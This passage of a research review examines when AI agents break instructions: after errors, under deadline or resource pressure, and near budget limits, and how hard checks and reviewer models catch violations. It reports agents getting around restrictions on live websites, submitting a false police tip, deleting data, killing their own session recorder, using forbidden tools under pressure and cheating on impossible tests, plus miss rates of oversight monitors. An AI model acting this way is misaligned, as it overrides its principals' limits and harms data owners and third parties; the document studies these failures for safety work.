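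Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the first two, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For the software and computer-use runs, the researchers also checked and standardised earlier datasets' labels, which marked each step as correct or incorrect.

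Many of the turning points Shen and colleagues found in coding runs would not count as mistakes here, because reading an unhelpful file does not commit the agent to anything.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 565 | 1,851 |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 46% | 45% |
| Wrong steps, as a share of all steps | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
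| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs with a mistake that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |

Agents solved the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs where they had made a mistake, including the biology runs. The software agents did much better than the others, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the feedback those agents get. A failing test shows the agent that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair.

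That is plausible, but the two groups were doing different tasks, and mistakes in the terminal tasks may be harder to recover from. Having too few steps left doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the part of the data that the researchers released as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in computer-use runs, which had a median length of 24 steps, and at step 14 in software runs, which had a median length of 23. The software agents therefore had fewer steps left but still recovered more often.

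Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. According to a judge model that read the agents' reasoning, software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases, yet usually solved the task anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but remained stuck. Within each group, agents that noticed were at most about two percentage points more likely to recover than agents that didn't.

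Many failures built up gradually instead of following from one mistake. In 588 runs, or 43 per cent of those that failed, the annotators found no single mistake to mark as the first.

### Whether one mistake causes the next

Agents were about 11 to 14 times as likely to make an error after a wrong step as after a correct one. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that errors spread through a run. If so, the steps just after a mistake are especially dangerous, and stopping the agent there would prevent further mistakes.

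But a mix of easy and hard runs also raises this ratio. Suppose that 90 per cent of runs are easy, with a 1 per cent chance of an error at each step, and 10 per cent are hard, with a 40 per cent chance. Suppose also that all runs are equally long and that what happens at one step has no effect on the next.

Easy runs then contribute errors at 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 per cent of all steps, and hard runs at 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent. About 82 per cent of errors therefore come from hard runs, where the next step has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Averaged over both kinds of run, an error is followed by another about 33 per cent of the time. Correct steps come mostly from easy runs, so an error follows them only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 9.5, close to the one for computer use, although no error in the example affects any later step.

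In the study, about 55 per cent of the software and computer-use runs contained no wrong step, compared with about 66 per cent in the invented example. If every step in every run had the same chance of an error, only about 5 per cent of runs of average length would have no wrong step. Real errors are therefore heavily concentrated in some of the runs, much as they are in the example.

Suppose instead that all runs are equally hard and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. A computer-use run of 31 steps would then have a 0.947^31, or about 18 per cent, chance of containing no errors. For a software run of 30 steps, the chance would be 0.97^30, or about 40 per cent. The actual shares of runs without errors were 55 per cent for computer use and 54 per cent for software. Variation in run length would narrow the gap, but probably wouldn't close it for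 computer use. So some runs seem to be riskier from the start, and this must account for part of the 11- to 14-fold difference.

An agent that builds on a false assumption will still make further mistakes, and a judge model classed more than half of all the mistakes as results of an earlier one. The share of mistakes that did not follow from an earlier one fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a run to 39 per cent in the last. However, the judge was given each run with the mistakes already marked and had to identify which ones followed from others, so it may have found connections too readily. One bad decision can also count several times. If an agent chooses a hopeless approach and then writes three files to carry it out, annotators could reasonably mark all four steps as wrong.

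An evaluator could test this by shuffling the steps within each run and counting how often two errors still fall side by side. Shuffling preserves the number of errors in each run but removes any effect of order. If back-to-back errors were just as common after shuffling, the fact that some runs are harder than others would be enough to explain them. If they were much rarer, errors would be coming in bursts, although a burst might only mean that the agent had reached a difficult part of the task. To settle that, the evaluator would have to restart the run from a saved point with the mistaken step corrected.

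The takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues are better evidence about broken instructions than any ratio from ordinary runs, because they show that earlier departures from instructions affect later ones in at least some models.

### How often anyone can spot the mistake

A check that switches on after a mistake needs a way to detect the mistake, and the agent itself is little help. When no error message appeared, agents noticed their first mistake only about one time in seven. The last step often doesn't reveal the failure either, since it looked correct in about 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs.

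Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in completed runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software engineering, finding the exact step 26.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer use, at 32.3 per cent. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to 48.7 and 54.2 per cent. The models did better on the biology runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2 per cent of the time, but those runs averaged only about 10 steps.

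The judges were better at detecting that a run contained a mistake than at locating it, and detection is enough for some purposes. But they made very different kinds of error. On software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 per cent of the runs with a mistake, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32 per cent of the runs with a mistake, and about a third of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Someone who switched judges could easily conclude that the agent had become more or less reliable even though it hadn't changed.

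A judge trained for the job can do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts at each task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. But Scout learned to recognise task errors, so it would need different training data to recognise an agent that does good work while breaking its instructions.

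All of these judges had access to the completed run. A monitor working during the run would have only the steps so far, and some mistakes become obvious only from what happens later.

### Unsafe actions and faults near the end

The researchers' list of mistakes includes ignoring an explicit instruction or limit, which is the closest the study comes to measuring broken instructions. But the list has 88 types, and two judge models agreed poorly on which one applied, scoring 0.30 on the agreement scale. The labels are therefore too unreliable for comparing compliance before and after an error.

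In a separate and more relevant safety audit of all the runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65 unsafe actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. It classified all 65 as unnecessary for the task and three-quarters as irreversible. The agent acknowledged a risk in only about 3 per cent of cases. These counts depend heavily on the judge. The number of solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14 across judges.

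Rahman and colleagues write that many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment had just run out of disk space. In another run, which also counted as solved, the agent killed the process recording its own session. These cases suggest that obstacles and dwindling resources can lead agents to act recklessly.

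But they are only individual cases. The paper doesn't group the 65 actions by their position in the run or by what came just before them. It also doesn't count the times an agent ran out of space and handled it safely. The audit judged whether an action was unsafe, not whether anyone had told the agent not to take it.

Fifty-four per cent of the unsafe actions came at steps that the annotators had labelled correct. An action can advance the task and still be one that no sensible owner of the data would have allowed. A monitor triggered only by task errors would have missed many of these unsafe actions.

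Some kinds of mistake gather near the end of a run. Faults in finishing the job, such as stopping while work remained, and in checking it, such as ignoring a failing test, appeared only in the last third, where they made up about 6 and 4 per cent of mistakes respectively. Problems with tools and the software environment fell from 14 per cent of mistakes in the first third to about 3 per cent in the last. Many developers write instructions against the finishing and checking faults, but these instructions hardly apply until the job is nearly done, so the pattern doesn't show that agents stop following them.

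### When a restriction blocks the task

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts real cases of Claude getting past restrictions into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

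Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for most of the cases, which is that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic calls this "persistence" and said it was changing its training to make it less likely.

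This is the most worrying response to a blocked action, and it happened on live websites. The agent behaved this way when it met an obstacle to its task, without a long history or a faulty summary. This is good evidence that a restriction can fail to stop an agent.

The cases alone can't show how often that happens. We would also need to count the times Claude met a restriction and stopped, asked for help or found a legitimate alternative. For a comparison, we would need similar tasks in which nothing blocked the agent.

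Some failures may not follow an obstacle. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website after being assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune reported nothing to suggest that a restriction had blocked an earlier attempt. The agent seems simply to have done a task that nobody should have given it on a real site, so a check that switched on only after a refusal would not have caught it.

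It is also debatable whether getting round a restriction always breaks an instruction. A person who tells an agent not to spend money has clearly given it a rule, but a payment page shows only that access costs money, and a limit in a tool may look like an ordinary technical fault. Developers who want an agent to treat such restrictions as rules should probably say so and tell it what to do instead, such as stop and report the problem.

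Some evidence suggests that agents usually follow a clear rule after a setback. In the rollback task by Ying and colleagues, agents that still had the restrictions in their full history kept to them even after the trial run had failed. But the researchers varied only whether agents had the rule, not whether they had a setback, so the results can't show how much the setback added to the risk.

To measure that, an evaluator could restart runs from just before a particular command, in three versions: the command works, it times out, or the program denies it and gives a reason. More violations after a timeout than after a success would show that being stuck makes violations more likely. If there were even more after a denial, that would show that the refusal has an additional effect. A refusal could just as well reduce violations, since it reminds the agent that there is a rule.

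### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task is identical except for a single change to the request, the state of the environment or the tools, which means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

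In 166 pairs, the agent can detect the problem before it uses any tools, for instance because the request lacks a needed detail or is contradictory. In the other 97, it discovers the problem only during the run, when a tool fails, two pieces of evidence conflict or a new risk emerges. In one task, the agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing from it. The file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should stop and ask.

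The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both halves of a pair right 59.5 per cent of the time, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50 per cent. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random would score at most 25 per cent.

An agent fails a pair if it either wrongly goes ahead or wrongly holds back, so a score of 59.5 per cent doesn't mean that it wrongly went ahead in the other 40 per cent of cases. For example, an agent that passed 80 per cent of the tasks where it should act and 75 per cent of those where it should stop would get about 60 per cent of pairs right if the two results were independent. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that being good at tasks in general did little to make a model good at stopping, so more capable models won't necessarily solve the problem.

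The benchmark doesn't directly measure broken instructions either. The agent should stop because going ahead would be wrong, harmful or unjustified, and often no one has explicitly told it to. About half of the tasks ask only for information, so the agent has no consequential action to hold back from, and a judge model decides from the final reply whether it has passed.

The pairs are still valuable because they compare the same agent on the same task with and without a particular obstacle, which is better evidence than a list of incidents. But they can't show whether an agent follows its instructions less well after an obstacle than it did earlier in the same run.

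Some agents in the study noticed a reason not to take an irreversible action only after taking it, and then declined to continue. This failure matters a great deal for the timing of checks. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat and reports that it couldn't complete the booking, which leaves the user with no flight. The final message sounds cautious, so a reviewer who read only that message might think the agent had behaved well.

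In cases like this, the agent does the damage before it meets the obstacle. A check triggered by the failed booking would come one step too late, but a check on the cancellation could have made the agent confirm first that a seat was available. The same would apply to an agent that deletes the old version of a file before finding out it can't produce the new one.

### Repeated failure and a "desperation" signal

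A single failed command may matter less than a string of them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used their access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states to look for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions.

According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity characteristic of each emotion. They then confirmed on a large collection of other documents that each pattern was strongest in passages clearly linked to its emotion. The "desperate" pattern therefore indicates that the model is processing something connected with desperation, but it does not establish that the model feels desperate.

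The researchers then gave the model programming problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating. In one, described by the technology news site The Decoder, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" signal rose steadily as attempts failed, and The Decoder says desperation pushed the model towards shortcuts.

This finding comes from following the model through repeated failures in a single task, unlike Anthropic's collection of incidents or the matched pairs in AgentAbstain. It offers a possible reason why instructions might weaken gradually as failures accumulate, instead of all at once when the agent hits an obstacle. But the increase with each failure was in an internal signal, not in a violation rate. Passing a test by trickery is plainly not what the user wanted, but it breaks an instruction only if the user prohibited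 it.

The tasks were also extreme because they couldn't be completed honestly, so the agent had to either cheat or admit failure. Most errors in ordinary work leave an honest way to continue. Even when a task is impossible, a developer can give the agent an honest option by telling it that it may stop and report that the requirement can't be met.

Most people who deploy agents cannot read a model's internal signals, but they can count consecutive failed attempts in any log and have the program pause the run or call a person after a certain number. The right number is unknown, but an evaluator could estimate it by recording instruction violations after one, two, three or more failures on the same problem.

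## When time, tokens or turns run low

An obstacle that blocks the permitted route to an agent's goal can push the agent towards breaking a rule. A shrinking budget could have the same effect by leaving too little time, or too few tokens or turns, to complete that route. In the coding run described earlier, asking the developer about leftover files at step 97 of 100 might leave the job unfinished, whereas asking at step 20 would barely affect the agent's chance of finishing.

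### Kinds of budget

A shortage makes an agent more likely to break a rule only if following the rule uses the resource that is short. Asking for approval takes one step and few tokens, but it may take hours if the developer is asleep. Running every test before reporting success also takes one step, but the output can fill much of the context window. So a deadline is more likely to make the agent skip approval, while a nearly full context window is more likely to make it skip the tests.

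*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, mainly the tokens a model uses to reason, from external budgets, such as the money, time or warehouse space its actions use.

The amount left can also differ from what the program reports to the agent and from what the model estimates. A limit the agent has no sign of can cut the run short but can't influence the agent before then, whereas a false warning may influence it as much as a true one. Most experiments on this subject warn the agent of a shortage that isn't real.

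### Whether agents notice a shortage

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can predict that they will run out of budget. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on box-pushing puzzles, factual searches, software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. The agents first did the tasks with no limit. The researchers then replayed each run, stopping at every step to tell the model how much it had used so far and ask how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that it could no longer finish within the budget.

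In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth.

These answers were still somewhat useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

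If agents cut corners only once they realise they are running out of time, tokens or turns, violations should therefore rise very late, if at all. But the study measured the models' estimates, not whether they broke instructions, and the models made those estimates because they were asked to. An agent busy with a difficult bug may never make such an estimate.

Agents can also largely ignore a budget they have been told about. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) put a price on every tool and gave agents a fixed budget for each question. In one test, GPT-5.4 had to answer 115 questions that required an expensive research tool. Reaching an answer cost about 322 units in total. The model never used the tool with a budget of 202 units, and used it once with 370. It used the tool only three times with 644, about twice what it needed, so a tight budget can't have been what was holding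 it back.

On 72 other questions, which a search using few units could answer, three models did spend more when their budget was larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent an average of 116 units with a budget of 90, already over the limit, and 248 with a budget of 480. At the largest budget, it used the tool that takes many units on 19.4 per cent of questions that didn't need it. In the main test, Gemini overspent on 99 per cent of the questions that needed few units, and Claude Sonnet on 74 per cent.

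Overspending is the study's closest example of a broken instruction. The other findings concern poor choices about what to buy. Each agent also had its budget from the start, so the results can't show whether an agent's behaviour changes as its budget runs down.

### Warnings about deadlines and shortages

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether agents break rules under pressure. It has 979 simulated scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission). Each scenario gives the agent a job and two tools that could complete it. The system prompt forbids one of the tools by name and explains the harm it would do. In one cybersecurity scenario, the forbidden tool gives the agent extra privileges so that it can read some logs.

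The permitted tool always fails. The agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in its own call, so it has nothing to fix. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

The agent has up to 12 turns to work before any pressure. It then receives 12 messages, with up to 12 turns after each one. Each message is more pressing than the last and comes from an equally or more senior sender. If the agent gives up, the next message arrives anyway. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

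Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure. In the time version, the deadline ranges from more than six months away in the mildest wording to less than an hour away in the most severe. The resource version describes shrinking computing power, memory and bandwidth, along with less reliable data and more expensive tool calls.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool. All 12 models are well behind today's best.

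| Model | No pressure | Time pressure | Resource pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 44.4 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 53.1 | 60.0 |
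| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 20.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

The models broke these instructions even though, when asked, they answered in more than 99 per cent of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

But the comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure. The first column covers one stage of up to 12 turns, while the others cover 13 such stages. If an agent had a 5 per cent chance of breaking the rule at each stage, regardless of pressure, it would break it in 5 per cent of runs by the end of the first stage and in 49 per cent by the end of the thirteenth.

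Sehwag and colleagues also report the stage at which violations happened, averaged over all six kinds of pressure. Combining this with the overall rates gives a rough rate of first violations at each stage. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate rose from about 4 per cent before any message to 28 per cent after the first one. For GPT-4o it rose from 4 to 11 per cent, but for Claude Sonnet 4 it hardly changed. So the messages, or the repeated prompting that came with them, affected some models.

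The rate then fell as the messages became more severe, to about 1 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4 per cent for GPT-4o by the last message. Part of the fall is due to selection, because the scenarios most likely to produce a violation drop out first. Still, if a growing shortage were the main cause, violations should be more common when the deadline is an hour away than when it is six months away.

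The other kinds of pressure had about the same effect. Violations averaged 48.2 per cent when the messages suggested that nobody was checking the agent's actions, and 42.8 per cent when they offered it more authority. Shortages of time and resources therefore don't seem to be unusually effective at causing violations. The shortages also weren't real. An agent told it had almost run out of tool calls still had up to 12 turns before the next message.

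Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the average violation rate, from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, although the system prompt still forbade its use and described the same harm. Some of the compliance in the original test must therefore have come from the tool's alarming name rather than from the rule.

### When the permitted route no longer fits

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) explains how a real shortage of time or steps might lead to violations. An agent needs both to carry out its required checks. When too little is left to do all the checks and finish the task, the agent has to either fail the task or skip some checks.

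Suppose an agent must get approval before deleting files. It needs five steps to get approval and finish the task, but only two if it deletes the files without asking. With five or more steps left, it can finish either way. With two, three or four left, it can finish only by breaking the rule. With one left, it can't finish even by breaking the rule.

On this account, the danger is limited to a short stretch near the end, and it starts earlier for rules that take longer to follow. The danger also depends on the agent knowing roughly how many steps it has and how many it needs, and the estimates in BAGEN give reason to doubt that it does. An agent can always stop and report that the work is unfinished.

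Jiang and Tang didn't test this directly. They adapted 1,000 tasks from three agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios, added strict constraints such as spending limits and banned tools, and applied pressure through the text of the task. Some tasks were impossible without breaking a constraint. At every step, an automatic checker recorded which constraints the agent had met.

The next table shows the average percentage of constraints that agents failed to meet (100 minus the paper's adherence rate) and the percentage of tasks in which they reached the goal. A run could count as a success even if the agent broke constraints on the way. For impossible tasks, a well-explained refusal also counted as a success.

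| Model | Constraints unmet, low pressure | Constraints unmet, high pressure | Goal reached, low pressure | Goal reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 67.8 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 67.2 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9 | 60.3 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8 | 53.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 45.5 | 60.9 | 69.0 |

All five models met fewer constraints under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. This fits GPT-4o, which reached more goals while breaking more constraints. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, since that model broke many more constraints and also reached fewer goals.

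One of their examples suggests that urgent wording can matter more than whether the permitted route is open. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent checked the trains, then decided to book a flight "as an exception". With the same timetable but no urgent wording, it declined to book one. This is only one pair of runs, chosen to illustrate the point.

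The researchers also tried hiding the pressure from the planning model. A separate model call read the user's messages and the tool errors, then passed on only the goal and the facts. Under high pressure, this cut the share of unmet constraints from 53.2 to 44.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 45.5 to 43.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Wording and raw error messages seem to explain some of the decline, but not most of it. Stating the constraints prominently and repeatedly cut the share from 67.2 to 59.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o did slightly worse.

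In a preliminary test on travel planning, Jiang and Tang extended the runs beyond 50 steps without adding urgent messages. Agents met fewer constraints in the longer runs. The context had also grown, so this is at least as much evidence about long runs as about a shortage of time, tokens or turns.

### When the budget is the rule

Sometimes the limit is itself an instruction, such as "use no more than ten tool calls". *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks, each with an average of seven types of constraint. These included limits on the number of exchanges, total tool calls and calls to particular tools. A program checked every step, ignored calls beyond the limit and sent the model a description of what it had done wrong.

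Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of its tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks without any violation, at 18.2 per cent. Among the resource limits, models most often broke the one on total tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training causes this by rewarding models for eventually succeeding through trial and error, however many calls that takes.

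Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.1 could reason before acting, it broke the limits on particular tools less often but broke the overall limit much more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of the restricted tools better but also explored more.

An agent limited to ten calls can break that limit only at the eleventh, so every violation comes after the budget has run out, even if the agent was equally careless throughout. The mistake may have been wasting four calls at the start. These results therefore don't show that agents become less obedient when their budget is low. To test that, an evaluator needs a rule that the agent could break at any point, such as the ban on deleting files unasked.

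### Stopping early near a context limit

In September 2025 the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix. It also took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even if there was plenty of room. Cognition calls this "context anxiety".

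The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures that were wrong. An agent that makes this mistake may stop too soon. The models in BAGEN instead underestimated how much they would need, which may lead an agent to carry on until the program cuts it off.

Cognition first tried telling the model not to wrap up early. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough, and the company had to repeat them at the end. It then found that switching on a context window of 1 million tokens but letting the agent use only 200,000 worked better, and the model behaved normally.

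Cognition's result is the best evidence that an agent's belief about its budget can change its behaviour. The company made the agent's context window appear larger without letting it use more, so a full context can't explain the difference. However, Cognition gives no figures for how often the model stopped early, and it reported unfinished work rather than broken instructions. Unfinished work can break an instruction, such as one to run all the tests before finishing, but an agent that stops early may also break fewer rules because it does less.

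Compaction frees space in the context window, but Anthropic found that it wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 in long tasks. Anthropic had to restart the agent with an empty context and a written handover.

When Anthropic used the same set-up with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, so the restarts were unnecessary. Developers should therefore test for early stopping in the model they are using, and again after changing models, instead of assuming that every model will have this problem near the end of its context window.

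### Late steps and low budgets

Ordinary logs can't easily show whether a low budget makes violations more likely, because other things also change late in a run. Long runs tend to be the harder ones, the context is long, and the agent has moved on to checking, tidying up and reporting. The agent may also have failed several times at the same problem, or a summary of its context may have left out the rule. Any of these could explain the late unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found.

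An evaluator can partly separate the effect of a low budget from the effect of a long run by randomly giving agents different step limits, such as 100 and 1,000, and comparing them at the same step. If both groups are equally likely to break a rule at step 90, a low budget probably isn't the cause. But agents with 100 steps may plan differently from the start, so the two groups may be doing different work by step 90, and some agents will have finished.

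A message about a deadline or shortage can lead some models to break a rule, especially if the permitted approach has already failed. PropensityBench gives good evidence of this, although the models it tested are old and its scenarios leave no honest way to finish the job. So far, there is much less reason to think that an agent becomes less obedient merely because few steps remain. Instructions may be least likely to hold when an urgent message arrives, which can happen at any point in a run.

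### Changing only the remaining budget

An evaluator can separate these causes by using the restart method described earlier and changing only the line that states how many steps the agent has left, for example 15 or 500.

The result would be more informative if some restarts contained an urgent message with no number, to show whether the agent is responding to the budget or just to the tone. The evaluator should also try many different budget amounts.

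If Jiang and Tang are right about shrinking budgets, violations should occur mostly when the agent has enough steps left for the shortcut but not for the permitted route. If violations instead rise steadily as the remaining steps fall from 500 to one, the agent is probably treating a low number as a general sign of urgency.

The message about the limit has the same effect on the agent's next action whether or not it is true, but a real limit may stop the run before the agent can repair damage or report it. The evaluator could therefore let some of the restarts continue with the stated limit enforced. Testing a nearly full context window is harder, because changing the amount of text changes more than the budget. Cognition's method avoids this by keeping the text the same and enlarging the apparent window.

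The experiment can be small if the effect is large. About 75 restarts of each version are enough to detect a rise in violations from 5 to 20 per cent.

Two studies have run parts of this experiment, but neither measured whether agents kept to their rules. Lin and colleagues returned models to saved points and asked them about their budgets, but did not let them continue the task. Shen and colleagues let coding agents continue after a restart and repeated some of the restarts with more steps available, but recorded only whether the agents solved the task.

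## Deciding where to enforce rules with hard checks

A developer can run a hard check on every action of a certain kind, such as every deletion, or only at certain points in the run, such as after an error, after compaction or when few steps remain. If every deletion is checked, the developer doesn't have to predict where the agent's instructions will fail. But each check takes time or compute, and it sometimes blocks harmless work. Running the check only at risky points avoids most of this overhead, but it works only if the developer has picked the right points.

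The check can be a few lines of code or a second model that judges the action, as long as a program outside the agent enforces the result.

### What a check is worth

The expected value of checking one action is

value = pLc − (1 − p)fB − k

Here p is the violation rate for that kind of action at that point in the run, L is the loss from a violation, and c is the chance that the check catches it. The chance that the check blocks a harmless action is f, the loss from each false block is B, and the overhead of running the check is k. Position in the run mainly affects p, and the kind of action mainly affects L.

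This example uses the invented figures c = 0.9, f = 1 per cent, B = $5 and k = $0.02. If 0.2 per cent of an agent's ordinary writes (changes to stored data) break a rule, and each violation loses $50, then checking a write prevents 0.002 × $50 × 0.9 = $0.09 of losses on average. False blocks cost about $0.05 per write and the check costs $0.02, which leaves a gain of $0.02. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, and for a violation rate of 2 per cent after an error.

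| Action | Loss | Value at p = 0.2% | Value after an error, p = 2% | Check pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial edit | $1 | −$0.07 | −$0.05 | 7.4% |
| Minor write | $20 | −$0.03 | $0.29 | 0.39% |
| Ordinary write | $50 | $0.02 | $0.83 | 0.16% |
| Irreversible deletion | $20,000 | $35.93 | $359.93 | 0.0004% |

Severity matters far more than position here. The deletion is worth checking even if only one in 250,000 deletions breaks the rule, so the developer can ignore where in the run it happens. The trivial edit isn't worth checking at either rate. Position changes the decision only for the minor write, where a check saves more than it costs only after an error.

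The tenfold rise after an error is also a made-up figure, because nobody has measured the real one. The largest measured rises came after summaries that had dropped a rule, and in those cases putting the rule back takes less work than adding checks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured values for c and f. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. A fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines actions the first flags, cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

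If the other invented figures stay the same, the fast stage alone would lose 35 cents on every ordinary write, nearly all of it from false blocks, while both stages together would gain 4 cents. On the irreversible deletion, the fast stage alone would gain about $37, compared with $33 for both stages. A check on the most serious actions should therefore err towards blocking, even if the same setting would block too much routine work.

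### Checks tied to a kind of action

Auto mode sorts actions largely by how much harm they could do. Reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the second model unless a narrower rule already allows them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar setup for Codex, in which the agent works freely inside its sandbox and a separate reviewer agent judges requests to go beyond it.

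Hard checks can catch violations that follow an error without having to detect the error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped the agent. A hard check that blocks publishing outside the company would do the same, whether or not an upload had just failed.

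The most useful test of simple coded checks is in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which uses the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by reading and changing a database. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, but the tools carry out any correctly formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

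The researchers put four checks between the agent and its tools. Before each change, a program reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The checks cover cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read.

With GPT-4o mini, now an old model, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 50 tasks with five runs each. The share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain in successful runs. These figures measure task success, but they partly reflect broken instructions because a forbidden change can leave the database wrong. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though nobody has repeated that test.

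The checks varied widely in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42, only 2 of which were violations. Leaving aside running costs, a check like the baggage one pays off only if preventing one violation is worth more than the cost of 20 false blocks, or $100 at the hypothetical $5 each.

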